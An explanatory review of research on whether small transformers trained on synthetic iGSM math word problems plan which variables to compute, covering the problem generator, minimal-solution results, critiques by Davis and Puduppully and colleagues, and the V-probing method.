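# Probing transformers for the variables they plan to compute in synthetic math problems

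## The generated problems, the trained models and the question asked of them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, writes text one small piece at a time. Interpretability research studies what happens inside such networks, including how much of an answer a network has worked out before it writes the first piece. Generated math word problems suit this question better than ordinary text, where nobody can say exactly what the writer should have settled in advance. The program that makes each problem keeps a complete record of which quantities depend on which, and researchers can search the network for traces of those dependencies.

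In the central study, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch using only generated problems. The trained models wrote solutions with almost no needless steps. Classifiers fitted to the networks' internal states could also predict, before the first step, which quantities the answer would need, and the researchers concluded that the models plan. Davis (2024), however, in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, called the problems gibberish and most of the claims untrue or misleading. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained such models again and argued that short solutions may result more from the way the generator poses its questions than from planning.

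### What the network computes and how a probe reads it

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Billions of times during training, the network is given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token xₜ. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions. To write, the trained network appends a probable token to the text and repeats the prediction. As Davis insists, training does not reward a correct answer as such, because the network learns to predict the next token, which is a different task from solving the problem.

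Most of these models have twelve layers between the input and the prediction. In each layer, attention brings information to a token position from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms it. Attention can't use later positions, so nothing the network computes while processing the second sentence can depend on the third. The layers run in a fixed order, once per token, which limits how long a chain of inferences the network can complete before it must produce the first token of its solution.

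After each layer, every token position holds a vector called the hidden state, which contains 768 numbers in these models. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token, and those after earlier layers carry intermediate results. Anything the network has computed but not yet written must be stored in hidden states, because it has no other working memory.

A linear probe tests whether a network's hidden states encode a property that is true of some texts and false of others, for example that the answer depends on the number of film studios in Central High. Researchers freeze the network's weights, run many texts through it, and collect the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive where the property holds and negative where it does not, and count how often the sign is right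 on new texts. High accuracy means that the information is present at that layer and position, and that a single hyperplane in the 768-dimensional space separates the cases. It does not mean that the network uses the information. The generated problems are harder to probe because the names of their quantities change from problem to problem, with around 100,000 possibilities. Ye and colleagues therefore append the name in question to the text and classify the hidden state at its end, a variant they call V-probing.

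### The problems

GSM8K, the usual collection of grade-school word problems, has about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a network from scratch. If a network has already been trained on web data, that data may include the test questions. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a generator, iGSM, that can make as many problems as training requires. Each problem is set in a hierarchy, such as schools that contain classrooms, which contain backpacks, which contain stationery. There are four such hierarchies (the others concern supermarkets, zoos and ecosystems), each with four levels and about 100 possible items per level. A single problem uses two to four neighbouring levels and a handful of items from each.

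The quantities in a problem are its variables. Ye and colleagues call them "parameters", a word that more often means the weights of a network. A stated variable has its own sentence, such as "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17." A derived variable is a total that follows from the hierarchy but has no sentence defining it. For example, the number of backpacks in each film studio is the number of school daypacks there plus the number of messenger backpacks. To add these, the model must know that both items are backpacks, which it can learn only over many problems because no single problem contains that information. Totals that span two levels also involve multiplication, such as the number of film studios times the number of backpacks in each. In the conference version of the study (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Physics of Language Models*), a derived variable that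 the problem text does not mention counts as zero.

In the dependency graph, an arrow from A to B means that computing B requires A. The graph has no cycles, so the variables can always be ordered so that each comes after its inputs. A stated variable has one to four inputs, one of which may be a random number. Its sentence defines it as a number from 0 to 22, or as a sum or difference of other variables, sometimes with a number added to the result or multiplied by it.

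The generator first builds the part of the graph needed for the answer. It starts with the query, the variable to be solved for, and works backwards through the variables it depends on until the solution requires the desired number of operations. It then adds the remaining stated variables, which may depend on anything already in the graph, including the query. Half of the time, it lets a new variable depend only on random numbers and other added variables that are independent of the necessary part, which keeps the unneeded variables from all coming at the end of the computation order. It then writes one sentence for each stated variable and shuffles the sentences so that their order does not reveal the order of the solution.

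All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and 17 + 13 makes 7. Results stay between 0 and 22, and even a small model can memorize the tables, so a wrong solution indicates faulty reasoning rather than bad arithmetic. Davis objects that under this rule, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies between them. He also objects that every sentence follows one rigid template and that the problems need no common sense, whereas GSM8K problems are short stories about things like selling milk or drinking soda. These are strong objections to drawing conclusions about the word problems people solve. They are weaker against using iGSM to test whether a transformer traces dependencies ahead of what it is writing, because a known graph matters more for that test than good English. Davis also allows that if this system does something, a large language model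 might be able to do it too.

The training text also contains a solution after each problem. Each sentence of the solution names one variable, assigns it a random letter and computes its value from letters defined in earlier sentences, as in "Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as W; so W = 13." The solution includes exactly the necessary variables, meaning the query and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly.

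### One problem worked through

In Ye and colleagues' easy example, the question is how many backpacks Central High has. Six shuffled sentences define the six stated variables in the problem's graph, and the other two variables are derived.

| Variable | How to compute it | Value | Necessary | Ready before the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance Studio's School Daypack | stated as a number | 17 | yes | yes |
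| Film Studio's Messenger Backpack | stated as a number | 13 | yes | yes |
| Central High's Film Studio | Dance Studio's School Daypack + Film Studio's Messenger Backpack | 7 | yes | no |
| Film Studio's School Daypack | 12 + Film Studio's Messenger Backpack + Central High's Film Studio | 9 | yes | no |
| Film Studio's Backpack (derived) | Film Studio's School Daypack + Film Studio's Messenger Backpack | 22 | yes | no |
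| Central High's Backpack (derived; the query) | Central High's Film Studio × Film Studio's Backpack | 16 | yes | no |
| Riverview High's Film Studio | 5 × (Film Studio's Backpack + Dance Studio's School Daypack) | 11 | no | no |
| Riverview High's Dance Studio | Film Studio's Backpack + Film Studio's Messenger Backpack + Film Studio's School Daypack + Central High's Backpack | 14 | no | no |

The published solution computes the values in the first six rows in order. Central High's only classrooms are film studios, so its backpacks total 7 × 22 = 154, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The solution doesn't compute the last two rows, although the statements also determine their values.

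Riverview High's Dance Studio is unnecessary because it depends on the query, Central High's Backpack, and so can be computed only after the answer is known. A variable is necessary only if the query depends on it, so a connection to the query is not enough. Puduppully and colleagues describe the query in every training problem as the variable on which nothing else depends. This is true within the necessary part of the graph but not always in the whole graph, since here the Dance Studio depends on the query.

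A variable is ready once the solution has computed all its inputs. Two variables are ready at the start. Both are necessary, and a correct minimal solution can vary only in their order. After that, one new variable becomes ready at a time until the fifth step, which computes the number of backpacks in a film studio. That result makes both Central High's Backpack and Riverview High's Film Studio ready. A procedure that computed whatever was ready could take an unnecessary step only at this point.

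The measure of difficulty is op, the number of arithmetic operations in the shortest solution. A variable with t inputs, counting the random number as an input, contributes max(1, t − 1) operations, so copying a number from the text counts as one operation. In the example, Film Studio's School Daypack has three inputs and contributes two operations, and the other five necessary variables contribute one each, so op = 7.

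### Models and test sets

The main model of Ye and colleagues has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 124 million weights. The only change is that it uses rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. The medium models were trained on problems with at most 20 stated variables and op ≤ 15, and the hard models on problems with at most 28 stated variables and op ≤ 21. Most of these problems are easy because the generator draws two random operation counts and keeps the smaller.

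The generator made fresh problems throughout training, so the appendix gives no training set size as such, and Davis complained that he could not find one. The appendix does give the training settings. A medium model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 512 windows of 768 tokens, or about 39 billion tokens. A hard model trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 256 windows of 1,024 tokens, or about 52 billion tokens.

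Some tests use new problems from the same range as training. Others are out of distribution because they need more operations than any training problem, with op 20 to 23 for the medium models and op 28 to 32 for the hard ones. Ye and colleagues kept the test texts about as long as the training texts, so the extra difficulty comes from the number of operations rather than the length of the text.

To keep test problems apart from training problems, the researchers reduced each solution to a template. They replaced every number with 0, renamed the letters in order of appearance, and replaced each variable's name with its type, stated or derived. They then used a hash function, which maps a text to a practically arbitrary number, to assign each template to training or testing, so no test solution shares its template with a training solution. They estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates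 at op 15 in the medium set and at least 90 trillion at op 21 in the hard set, far too many for a network of this size to store. Davis finds this unimpressive because 7 billion templates over 15 operations amounts to only a few choices per operation (he gives 3.9, though the fifteenth root is closer to 4.5). Both points are valid, since the split rules out recall of whole templates, but any two solutions still share most of their individual steps, which a model can learn from training.

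Because the format is so rigid, a program can check whether every step of a solution uses only letters already defined, computes each variable from the right inputs, and gets the arithmetic right. By this standard, the medium model of Ye and colleagues solved 99.1% of problems at op 15 and 76.8% at op 23. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and got 98.3% and 39.7%. Performance within the training range is solid, but results beyond it vary a good deal from one training run to another, which matters for any claim that rests on the harder tests.

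The question also varies in position, coming after the statements in question-last problems and before them in question-first problems. This matters for planning because hidden states can draw only on earlier text. In a question-last problem, the model therefore cannot tell which variables will be necessary while it reads the statements. It can begin to sort them only when it reaches the question, a few tokens before the solution has to start.

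A re-asked problem keeps the original statements but moves the question to another variable. In the easy example, six variables are necessary for the original question. Three would be necessary if the question were about Central High's Film Studio, and seven if it were about Riverview High's Dance Studio. The generator had built the necessary part of each training graph around its query, so the models were not trained on questions placed this way.

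### Six properties and the question behind them

Ye and colleagues probed for six properties. Here G is the dependency graph, q is the query, and C is the set of variables the solution has computed so far. The examples in the table describe the state after the fifth step of the easy problem, when only the query remains to be computed.

| Symbol | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dep(A, B) | arrows in G lead from B to A, directly or through other variables | true for A = Central High's Backpack and B = Dance Studio's School Daypack; false with the two exchanged |
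| nece(A) | A = q, or dep(q, A) is true | true for Central High's Backpack; false for both Riverview variables |
| known(A) | A is in C | true for Film Studio's Backpack; false for Central High's Backpack |
| value(A) | the value of A, from 0 to 22, if known(A) is true; otherwise 23 | 22 for Film Studio's Backpack; 23 for Central High's Backpack |
| can_next(A) | all direct inputs of A are in C | true for Central High's Backpack and for Riverview High's Film Studio |
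| nece_next(A) | can_next(A) and nece(A) are both true | true for Central High's Backpack; false for Riverview High's Film Studio |

The properties differ in how much a network must read before it can compute them. The property dep depends only on the statements, so in question-last problems the researchers probed for it before the question. The property nece also depends on the question, so they probed for it at the question's end. In question-first problems, they probed for both after the last statement. The other four properties change as the solution grows, so they probed for these before the solution's first sentence and after each sentence.

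The properties also differ in difficulty. Before the first step C is empty, so a variable is ready if its sentence gives a plain number or if it is one of the totals that count as zero. A network can mostly recognize that from one sentence. Whether a variable is necessary may depend on a chain that runs through half the problem. The property dep is harder still when the network must determine it for every pair of variables, which is what all-pairs dependency means. The easy example has 56 ordered pairs, and in 25 of them the first variable depends on the second. In 11 of those 25, the first variable is one of the two Riverview variables, and the answer requires none of these dependencies.

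A minimal solution does not reveal whether the model decides what to compute before it writes or step by step as it writes. The model may have identified all the necessary variables by the end of the question, so that the solution only carries out a finished list. Or it may have chosen only the next sentence, then searched again after each one with more values already written down. Working step by step would also take some looking ahead, because the network has to connect a number with the query somehow to tell whether the question needs it. But the network would never have to hold the whole list at once, and in the easy example it would write the same six sentences either way.

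## What the written solutions show about planning

Ye and colleagues distinguish two levels of reasoning skill by whether a model's solutions include needless steps. A level-0 model computes every variable by brute force, while a level-1 model computes only those needed for the answer. In their example, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem asks for Y. A level-1 solution computes X and then Y. A level-0 solution also computes E. Both solutions give Y = 7, so the researchers had to count steps as well as check answers.

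### Counts of unneeded variables

The researchers gave each model 4,096 problems of each type, kept the solutions that were correct in every step, and counted the variables in them that were not needed to answer the query. On standard problems, the average number of unnecessary variables per solution rounds to 0.00, even when the problems require more operations than any in training.

Ye and colleagues conclude from this that the models have reached level 1, and they suggest that a model forms a plan before it writes. They make a stronger claim on a slide for the conference presentation, which says that the models mentally compute both the order of the steps and the shortest solution. They are surprised partly because people usually reason backwards from the question and note on paper what they will need, while the models have no scratch paper and their first sentence is already a step of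 the solution.

Solutions to re-asked problems, where the question now asks about a different variable, contain more unnecessary steps. The table gives the average number of unneeded variables per correct solution. The operation counts are for each problem as first generated, so the new question may require fewer operations.

| Model and format | All training difficulties | Hardest training difficulty | Hardest test difficulty |
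|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, question-last | 0.01 | 0.09 (op 15) | 0.12 (op 23) |
| Medium, question-first | 0.03 | 0.10 (op 15) | 0.16 (op 23) |
| Hard, question-last | 0.06 | 0.34 (op 21) | 0.44 (op 32) |
| Hard, question-first | 0.07 | 0.30 (op 21) | 0.42 (op 32) |

The highest average for the medium question-last model was 0.14 extra variables per solution, at op 22. These averages are small, but an average of 0.44 could mean that almost half of the solutions contain one extra variable or that a few contain many.

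### Whether short solutions require a finished plan

Davis rejects nearly every other claim in the study, but he accepts that the solutions are minimal and finds this rather interesting. He argues that it makes the claim of advance planning redundant, because the system could not reliably write the shortest solution without computing the entire solution before it began.

A network can write minimal solutions by looking for one step at a time, so these solutions do not show that it planned ahead, and there is still reason to probe for a plan. The network could start at the query and move to any input that the solution has not computed yet, then to an uncomputed input of that variable, and so on. The dependency graph has no cycles, so the walk must end at a variable whose inputs are all known. That variable is ready to compute, and it is necessary because the walk reached it from the query.

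In the easy example, the walk can go from Central High's Backpack to Central High's Film Studio, and from there to Dance Studio's School Daypack, which the problem gives as 17. The network can now write its first sentence, even though the walk has not yet reached Film Studio's Backpack or Film Studio's School Daypack, both of which are needed for the answer. Five more walks, each starting from the query, supply the other five sentences, and the network never needs the full list.

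A minimal solution implies only that, by the time the network names a variable, it has found one that is both necessary and ready to compute. Each sentence gives the variable's name before the arithmetic, an order Ye and colleagues chose because it gave better accuracy than starting with the calculation. They are more careful than Davis about timing. They say that a model must tell necessary variables from unnecessary ones to write the shortest solutions, but they treat how early it does so as a separate question, which they use probes to answer.

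To have computed the entire solution, in Davis's wording, the network would need the values as well as a list of names. An experiment by Puduppully and colleagues makes this doubtful for long problems. They trained a network of the same size to give the answer without writing any steps. It solved every test problem with up to four operations, 94.4% of those with seven, 58.2% of those with ten and 24.7% of those with fifteen. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. At fifteen operations, the model trained on ordinary solutions answers 98.8% of problems correctly, and 99.9% of its solutions are minimal. The comparison is not exact, since bare answers give a network less to learn from than worked solutions do. Still, the models write minimal solutions at lengths where a network of this size apparently cannot do the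 whole calculation in advance.

The same experiment shows that these networks can work through several dependent steps before writing anything, so they seem able to plan a short problem completely. Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues also supports this. They scrambled roughly the first 30% of the sentences in each training solution into a single block of tokens in random order and left the rest readable. The resulting model writes a scrambled block, then continues with normal sentences, and still solves 74.9% of problems at op 15. In one published example, the readable part uses the values 13 and 22 for letters that appear earlier only inside the block, and both values are correct. To write a block that mixes fragments of several sentences, the network presumably has to work on several variables at once. However, these models had unusual training, and a network that can look several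 steps ahead when trained to might not do so when ordinary solutions let it proceed one step at a time.

Davis's observation that training rewards predicting the next token supports a better argument for advance planning than the one he gives. The generator writes the necessary variables in a random valid order. In the easy example, the solution can open with Dance Studio's School Daypack or with Film Studio's Messenger Backpack. A network that has found only one of them will predict the first sentence badly in many problems. To minimize its loss, it should spread its probability over every variable that is both necessary and ready. The right probability for each variable also depends on how the remaining steps can be ordered, so an ideal predictor would benefit from information about the whole necessary part of the graph. But this argument is only about what training rewards, and a network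 may fall short of the ideal even if its most probable choice is right at every step.

### How much there was to leave out

A model can show that it avoids unnecessary steps only on problems where such steps are possible. Puduppully and colleagues counted the unneeded stated variables in the medium test problems and found few, because a problem can have at most 20 stated variables and longer solutions need more of them. In half of the problems at op 20, every stated variable is needed, so a level-0 procedure that computed every variable in the graph would also produce a minimal solution.

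The table combines these counts with the results of a training experiment. The researchers trained two more models on full solutions, which compute every variable in the problem in a random valid order. One was trained only on full solutions, and the other on a mix of 90% full and 10% minimal solutions.

| | op 15 | op 20 | op 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded stated variables per problem | 2.66 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
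| Problems without any | 37.8% | 49.9% | 60.0% |
| Minimal outputs after training on minimal solutions | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Minimal outputs after training on 90% full solutions | 73.9% | 75.2% | 77.7% |
| Minimal outputs after training on 100% full solutions | 40.2% | 50.8% | 60.9% |

Many of the problems have nothing to leave out, which inflates the averages of Ye and colleagues but does not fully account for them. If the standard model wrote minimal solutions for all of these problems, they account for 49.9 of the 98.7 percentage points at op 20. The remaining 48.8 points must come from the 50.1% of problems with unneeded statements, so the model wrote minimal solutions for at least 97% of those. The same calculation gives at least 99.8% at op 15 and about 84% at op 23. The model therefore almost always leaves out unneeded statements on problems as long as the longest in training,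 but does so noticeably less often at op 23.

### Training on full solutions

By contrast, the model trained only on full solutions computes 2.45 unneeded variables per solution at op 15, close to the average of 2.66 in the problems. Its share of minimal solutions is 40.2%, barely above the share of problems with no unneeded variables. The model's share rises to 60.9% at op 23 because harder problems have fewer unneeded variables.

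Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the training solutions strongly affect whether a model's own solutions are minimal. They are plainly right, and this rules out the idea that these models learn to write minimal solutions on their own. Ye and colleagues deliberately made their training solutions minimal to imitate textbooks.

It is less clear whether this weakens the case for planning. Training on minimal solutions explains why a model tends to write short solutions, but not how it finds the necessary variables in a new problem, where those variables are different each time and the sentences come in random order. To imitate minimal solutions on new problems, the model must still somehow separate necessary variables from unnecessary ones.

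The model for which only 10% of training solutions were written to be minimal supports this reading. At op 15, it left out every unneeded variable in at least 58% of the problems that had one, by the same calculation as before. A likely reason is that the researchers had the models always choose the most probable token. This favours necessary variables, because they appear in both kinds of training solution while unneeded ones appear in only one. A solution also looks increasingly like the minimal kind after several steps without an unneeded variable. Both effects require the model to distinguish necessary variables from unneeded ones, even though most of its training solutions did not require it to.

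On problems at op 15, the model trained only on full solutions answered 86.5% correctly, compared with 98.8% for the standard model. At op 23, the full-solution model did better, with 68.7% against 58.0%. A second full-solution run scored 67.0% at op 23, and two other standard runs scored 47.3% and 58.5%. Puduppully and colleagues treat gaps of ten points at this level as noise, so the advantage is uncertain. If the advantage is real, it may arise because full solutions contain more steps, which makes the long test problems less unfamiliar. Either way, a level-0 model can solve these problems reasonably well, so a high score alone is not evidence of planning.

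### Moving the question

Puduppully and colleagues also suggest that a model could write minimal solutions without using the question to choose which variables to compute. They argue that every training problem asks for the sink of the dependency graph, the variable on which nothing else depends, so the variables needed for the answer are exactly those on the chain that ends at the sink. A model could simply compute towards the sink and appear to have selected what the question needs. The researchers devised two tests to distinguish these possibilities. One adds unneeded statements and keeps the question the same, while the other asks about a different variable and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

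They added unneeded statements by enlarging the problems to four levels with four items each and allowing up to 48 stated variables. A typical problem then contains 6 to 11 sentences that aren't needed to answer the question, and about a third of these define variables that depend on the necessary ones. They also changed the question in generated problems to ask about a randomly chosen variable, as Ye and colleagues had done. The table shows the standard model's results at op 20, with 1,024 problems in each row.

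| Problems | Question | Unneeded statements | Correct answers | Padded solutions among correct answers | Unneeded variables per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | 1 | 84.5% | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| Standard | re-asked | 2–9 | 86.9% | 3.7% | 0.18 |
| Enlarged | original | 6 | 67.6% | 1.3% | 0.01 |
| Enlarged | re-asked | 6–15 | 76.3% | 9.6% | 0.77 |

With the original question, the solutions stay minimal even when the problem contains many more unnecessary variables. This largely answers the worry that they were minimal only because there was little to leave out. It also shows that the model doesn't compute everything connected to the necessary variables, since it omits the added variables, many of which depend on the necessary ones.

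Re-asking makes padded solutions several times as common in both the standard and the enlarged problems. The results for problems generated at op 15 are similar, with 2.6% and 9.7% of correct answers padded. Re-asking also leaves more statements unneeded, but the position of the question matters more than the number of unneeded statements. The enlarged problems at op 10 with the original question have about 11 unneeded statements, and only 0.4% of the correct solutions to them are padded.

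At most one correct solution in ten is padded with unneeded variables, but the padded ones contain about five each on average in the standard problems and eight in the enlarged ones. These averages come from dividing the average number of unneeded variables by the share of padded solutions. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded variables computed belong to the original question's chain, although that chain supplies only 18–28% of those available. Puduppully and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about the organs of manatees in a salt marsh. They say that if the question moves to an earlier variable in the chain, the model "tends to" compute the rest of the old chain as well, but almost never the number of walruses in the estuary, which was irrelevant from the start. "Tends to" is too strong, given how few solutions are padded.

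### The premise about the sink

The query may not be a sink, since an unneeded variable can depend on it. In the easy example, Riverview High's Dance Studio depends on the query, so the query is not a sink. The two Riverview variables are both sinks, because nothing depends on them. In the manatee problem, the query is a sink, but so is the number of walruses, since no other variable uses it.

The premise holds when a problem has no unneeded statements, because every variable then leads to the query and the query comes last. About half of the problems at op 20 are like this. In the others, a model that worked toward a sink while ignoring the question could easily pick the wrong sink. If it chose Riverview High's Dance Studio in the easy example, it would compute the right answer and then write another step.

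The argument does not depend on the sink, however. In every training problem, the generator builds one group of variables around the query, and the solution always computes the whole group. A network could learn to recognize such a group from how its variables depend on one another, and to compute all of it whenever the question concerns it. This strategy would never produce an unnecessary step during training. Re-asking is the first situation in which part of the group is unnecessary, and the extra variables come overwhelmingly from that part. This version of the argument fits how the generator works and keeps the criticism's main point, that the standard test problems cannot distinguish this strategy from deciding anew what each question requires.

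Ye and colleagues found that models that see the question first compute about as many unneeded variables as models that see it last. At the hardest test difficulty, the question-first models average 0.16 and 0.42 unneeded variables, against 0.12 and 0.44 for the question-last models. If the padding arose mainly because a question-last model commits to the generator's chain while reading the statements and fails to revise it in the few tokens after the question, the question-first models should avoid most of it. The cause seems instead to lie in what the models learned from the training problems.

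### What the re-asked solutions still support

In one published solution to a re-asked problem, the model answers the new question but also computes steps left over from the old one. The generator's original question was how many bones a mahi-mahi has, and Puduppully and colleagues replaced it with how many animals are in Niagara Falls Aviary. The model's solution gives the correct answer, 8, in 15 steps, of which 11 are necessary. The other four belong to the chain for the original question and run from the number of sardines in a dolphin lagoon to a bone of the salmon.

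The solution then drops the old chain. It never reaches the bones of the mahi-mahi, and instead computes the aviary's two enclosures and the animals in them, which the original question did not need. Nothing else in the problem depends on the new query, so moving the question away from a sink cannot have caused the extra steps here. A model that only followed the generator's chain could not have written this solution, nor could one that worked out the right list of variables in advance and kept to it.

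Most solutions to the re-asked problems are cleaner than this. Among the correct ones, about 96–97% are minimal in the standard problems and 90% in the enlarged ones. If the model always computed the generator's chain, it would pad its solution whenever the new question left part of that chain unneeded, which should happen in far more than one problem in ten. Puduppully and colleagues therefore go too far when they call minimality a property of how the questions are posed. Their experiments show only that the original chain measurably influences the model's choices and that tests with the original question hide this influence.

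The percentages cover only correct answers, and padding may be more common in wrong ones. At op 20, the model got 13% of the re-asked standard problems wrong and 24% of the enlarged ones. Puduppully and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if only the final result was right, while Ye and colleagues kept only solutions without a faulty step. On standard problems at op 20, 7.5% of the right answers from Puduppully and colleagues' model came with an invalid solution.

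Solutions with unnecessary variables contain five to eight of them on average. If the model chose each step afresh and only occasionally made a mistake, most of these solutions should contain just one, so something seems to persist from one step to the next. It could be a faulty list of variables that the model computed before the first step, and Ye and colleagues do find that their probes often classify the extra variables as necessary. But the same pattern could arise without a list. A model that searched again before every sentence would be misled by the same group of variables each time, and each unnecessary step it had already written would make the next one in that chain ready to compute.

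## How the variable-specific probe works and what it can detect

If a network identifies the necessary variables before its first step, its hidden states must encode them by the end of the question. An ordinary linear probe can test for only one variable name at a time, and there are too many possible names to test this way. Each of the four hierarchies has three pairs of neighbouring levels, and each pair of levels allows about 100 × 100 combinations of items, which gives about 120,000 names for stated variables alone. The property dep concerns two variables at once, and there are billions of possible pairs.

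A separate probe for every name would need about 92 million weights, three quarters as many as the model has. It could also fail on a network that does have a list of variables. A medium problem has at most 20 stated variables, so a network can represent them without reserving a direction in its 768-dimensional hidden state for every possible name. A fixed hyperplane can't read such a list because it can't first find the right entry.

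V-probing adds the variable's name to the text instead of reading the hidden state at the variable's own sentence. In a question-last problem, that hidden state comes before the question, and derived variables have no sentence of their own.

### The procedure

Ye and colleagues cut the text at the point they want to examine. To probe for nece in the easy example, they would keep the six statements and the question and drop the solution. They append a start marker, the name of a variable, such as "Riverview High's Film Studio", and an end marker. For dep they append two names. The frozen network processes the whole text, and a linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state at the end marker. For Riverview High's Film Studio, the correct output is "not necessary". The classifier chooses between true and false for most properties, and among 24 classes for value.

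The markers never occur in the model's training data, and a problem that breaks off into a bare name is very different from a normal one. Ye and colleagues therefore let the probe adjust the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. The probe replaces this table E, which has one row of 768 numbers per token, with E + PQ, where P has eight columns and Q has eight rows. The change to each token's vector is then a combination of the same eight directions. Training the probe changes only P, Q and the classifier.

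With GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, P and Q together have 8 × (50,257 + 768) = 408,200 entries, and a two-class classifier adds about 1,500. These added weights equal a third of one percent of the model's weights. Most rows of P have no effect because the generator takes its names from only about 1,600 items, so probably only tens of thousands of the added weights matter. Ye and colleagues argue that because the addition is so small, high accuracy must come mostly from the pretrained model.

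The probe has few weights, but it gets a great deal of training.

| | Medium model | V-probe on it | Hard model | V-probe on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights | about 124 million | about 410,000 | about 124 million | about 410,000 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Texts per step | 512 | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Texts in total | 51.2 million | 25.6 million | 51.2 million | 12.8 million |

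The comparison somewhat overstates the probe's training relative to the model's, because the model learns from every token of its texts, which can hold several problems with their solutions, while the probe learns only from the label at the end marker. Even so, millions of labelled examples are enough for the probe to learn any shortcut that the frozen network makes available.

To make these examples, the researchers randomly choose up to ten per problem for each property, without repeats. They pick variables with equal probability from the whole dependency graph, whether stated or derived, and pick two different ones for dep. For the four properties that change as the solution grows, they also pick the position at random. The easy example has eight variables, so it can supply eight examples for nece, six of them true. The probe's training and test problems have different solution templates,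 as the model's do, and each reported accuracy uses at least 4,096 problem-variable pairs.

The researchers probe only for variables in the graph. The total number of backpacks at Riverview High is a sensible quantity in the easy example, but no variable in the graph uses it, so they would not probe for it. High accuracy therefore applies only to the variables that the generator included.

### What the two baselines rule out

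The first baseline is majority guessing, which always gives the more common label. Always answering "false" would be right 83% of the time for dep and 92% for nece_next, because most pairs of variables are unconnected and few variables are both ready and necessary at a given moment. For these two properties, Ye and colleagues also report accuracy on true and false cases separately, which reveals whether a probe merely favours one label. The labels for nece are skewed towards "true" in long medium problems, because most of the variables in them are necessary.

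For the second baseline, Ye and colleagues train the same kind of V-probe on a transformer with random weights. This comparison is informative because even random layers mix their inputs in ways that a classifier can exploit, and the adjustable embeddings help. When the pretrained model gives much higher accuracy, they conclude that the signal comes entirely or almost entirely from the pretrained weights rather than from the probe's training.

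The baselines don't rule out shortcuts that a trained network can use and a random one can't. One crude rule is to call a variable necessary if its name appears anywhere outside its own definition. In the easy example, this rule rejects both Riverview variables and accepts the other six, which is correct for all eight. A trained network can presumably match a name to its earlier mentions easily, since it must do so to copy values into a solution, while a random network would match them poorly. In the manatee problem from Puduppully and colleagues, the rule mislabels two of six variables, because the salivary glands and the total number of organs per manatee are both necessary and neither name appears outside its own definition. But a rule that works fairly often could lift accuracy above both baselines even if the network doesn't trace dependencies. Re-asked problems offer a partial check,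 because the rule hardly depends on the question.

### Before the name or after it

If the accuracy is high and no shortcut explains it, the conclusion about the pretrained weights holds. Ye and colleagues also claim that the model already knows the full list of necessary variables before it starts the solution. The V-probe can't establish this by itself, because it takes its reading after the network has processed the variable's name.

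A name such as "Riverview High's Film Studio" adds about half a dozen tokens. These tokens and the end marker pass through all twelve layers, and in each layer attention can bring in information from any statement and from the question. The classifier receives only the output of the last layer.

A V-probe could score 100% on two imaginary networks even if only the first had identified the necessary variables before the researchers appended a name. In the easy example, the first network reads the question, works back from the query, Central High's Backpack, and marks six variables as necessary. When the researchers append "Film Studio's School Daypack", it retrieves the mark. The second network records only which variables each statement connects and which variable is the query. When the same name is appended, it follows the connections from the school daypacks to Film Studio's Backpack and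 then to Central High's Backpack, so the hidden state at the end marker encodes "necessary". When the name is Riverview High's Film Studio, it finds no connection to the query.

People often do the same thing. Someone who has just read a recipe can say whether the eggs are for the sauce by thinking back over the steps, without having sorted the ingredients beforehand.

The information is present before the name in both networks, because the input vectors of the problem's tokens contain the whole text, and the text determines which variables are necessary. The networks differ in how much computation remains after the question. An ordinary linear probe allows only a weighted sum for that remaining work, while a V-probe allows twelve layers of a network trained on millions of these problems. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare probes to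 craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials, and in this comparison the V-probe's tools include the entire trained network.

The difference is also a matter of degree. A network might connect each variable to its direct inputs while reading, perhaps follow chains of two or three links, and complete longer chains only when a name requires them.

Probing the layers one by one does not remove the ambiguity. Ye and colleagues found that shallow layers are best at identifying necessary variables close to the query, and that deeper layers also identify distant ones. The network appears to follow a chain link by link, but it could do so at the end of the question or after the name, because these readings come from the same kind of appended text.

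The adjusted embeddings cause a separate issue because they apply to the tokens of the math problem as well as to the appended name. The frozen network therefore receives slightly altered input, and its hidden states at the end of the question may differ from those it has when it writes a solution. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about its own probe, which combines a question with a sentence and has fully trainable token embeddings. Changes to the embeddings can spread through frozen layers, so the study adds a stricter version that trains only the separator token and the output classifier. A V-probe that trained only its markers and classifier would leave the math problem's hidden states as they are in normal use.

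V-probing has received little published scrutiny. In his review, Davis writes that he has not examined the probing methods and is not an expert in them. Puduppully and colleagues mention the probes as earlier evidence for planning, but they study only the written solutions in their own experiments. Ye and colleagues left the method out of the conference version of their paper for lack of space, although they say the conference reviewed the full paper.

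### The case for a list made in advance

One defence of V-probing is that it adds too few weights for them to solve the task by themselves. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), which applies the technique to large language models with rank-4 weight changes, uses information theory to argue this for sufficiently complex tasks. The claim is plausible for iGSM too, since a few tens of thousands of weights can hardly contain a procedure for tracing dependencies through new problems. But the frozen layers could still do all of the computation after they receive the variable's name.

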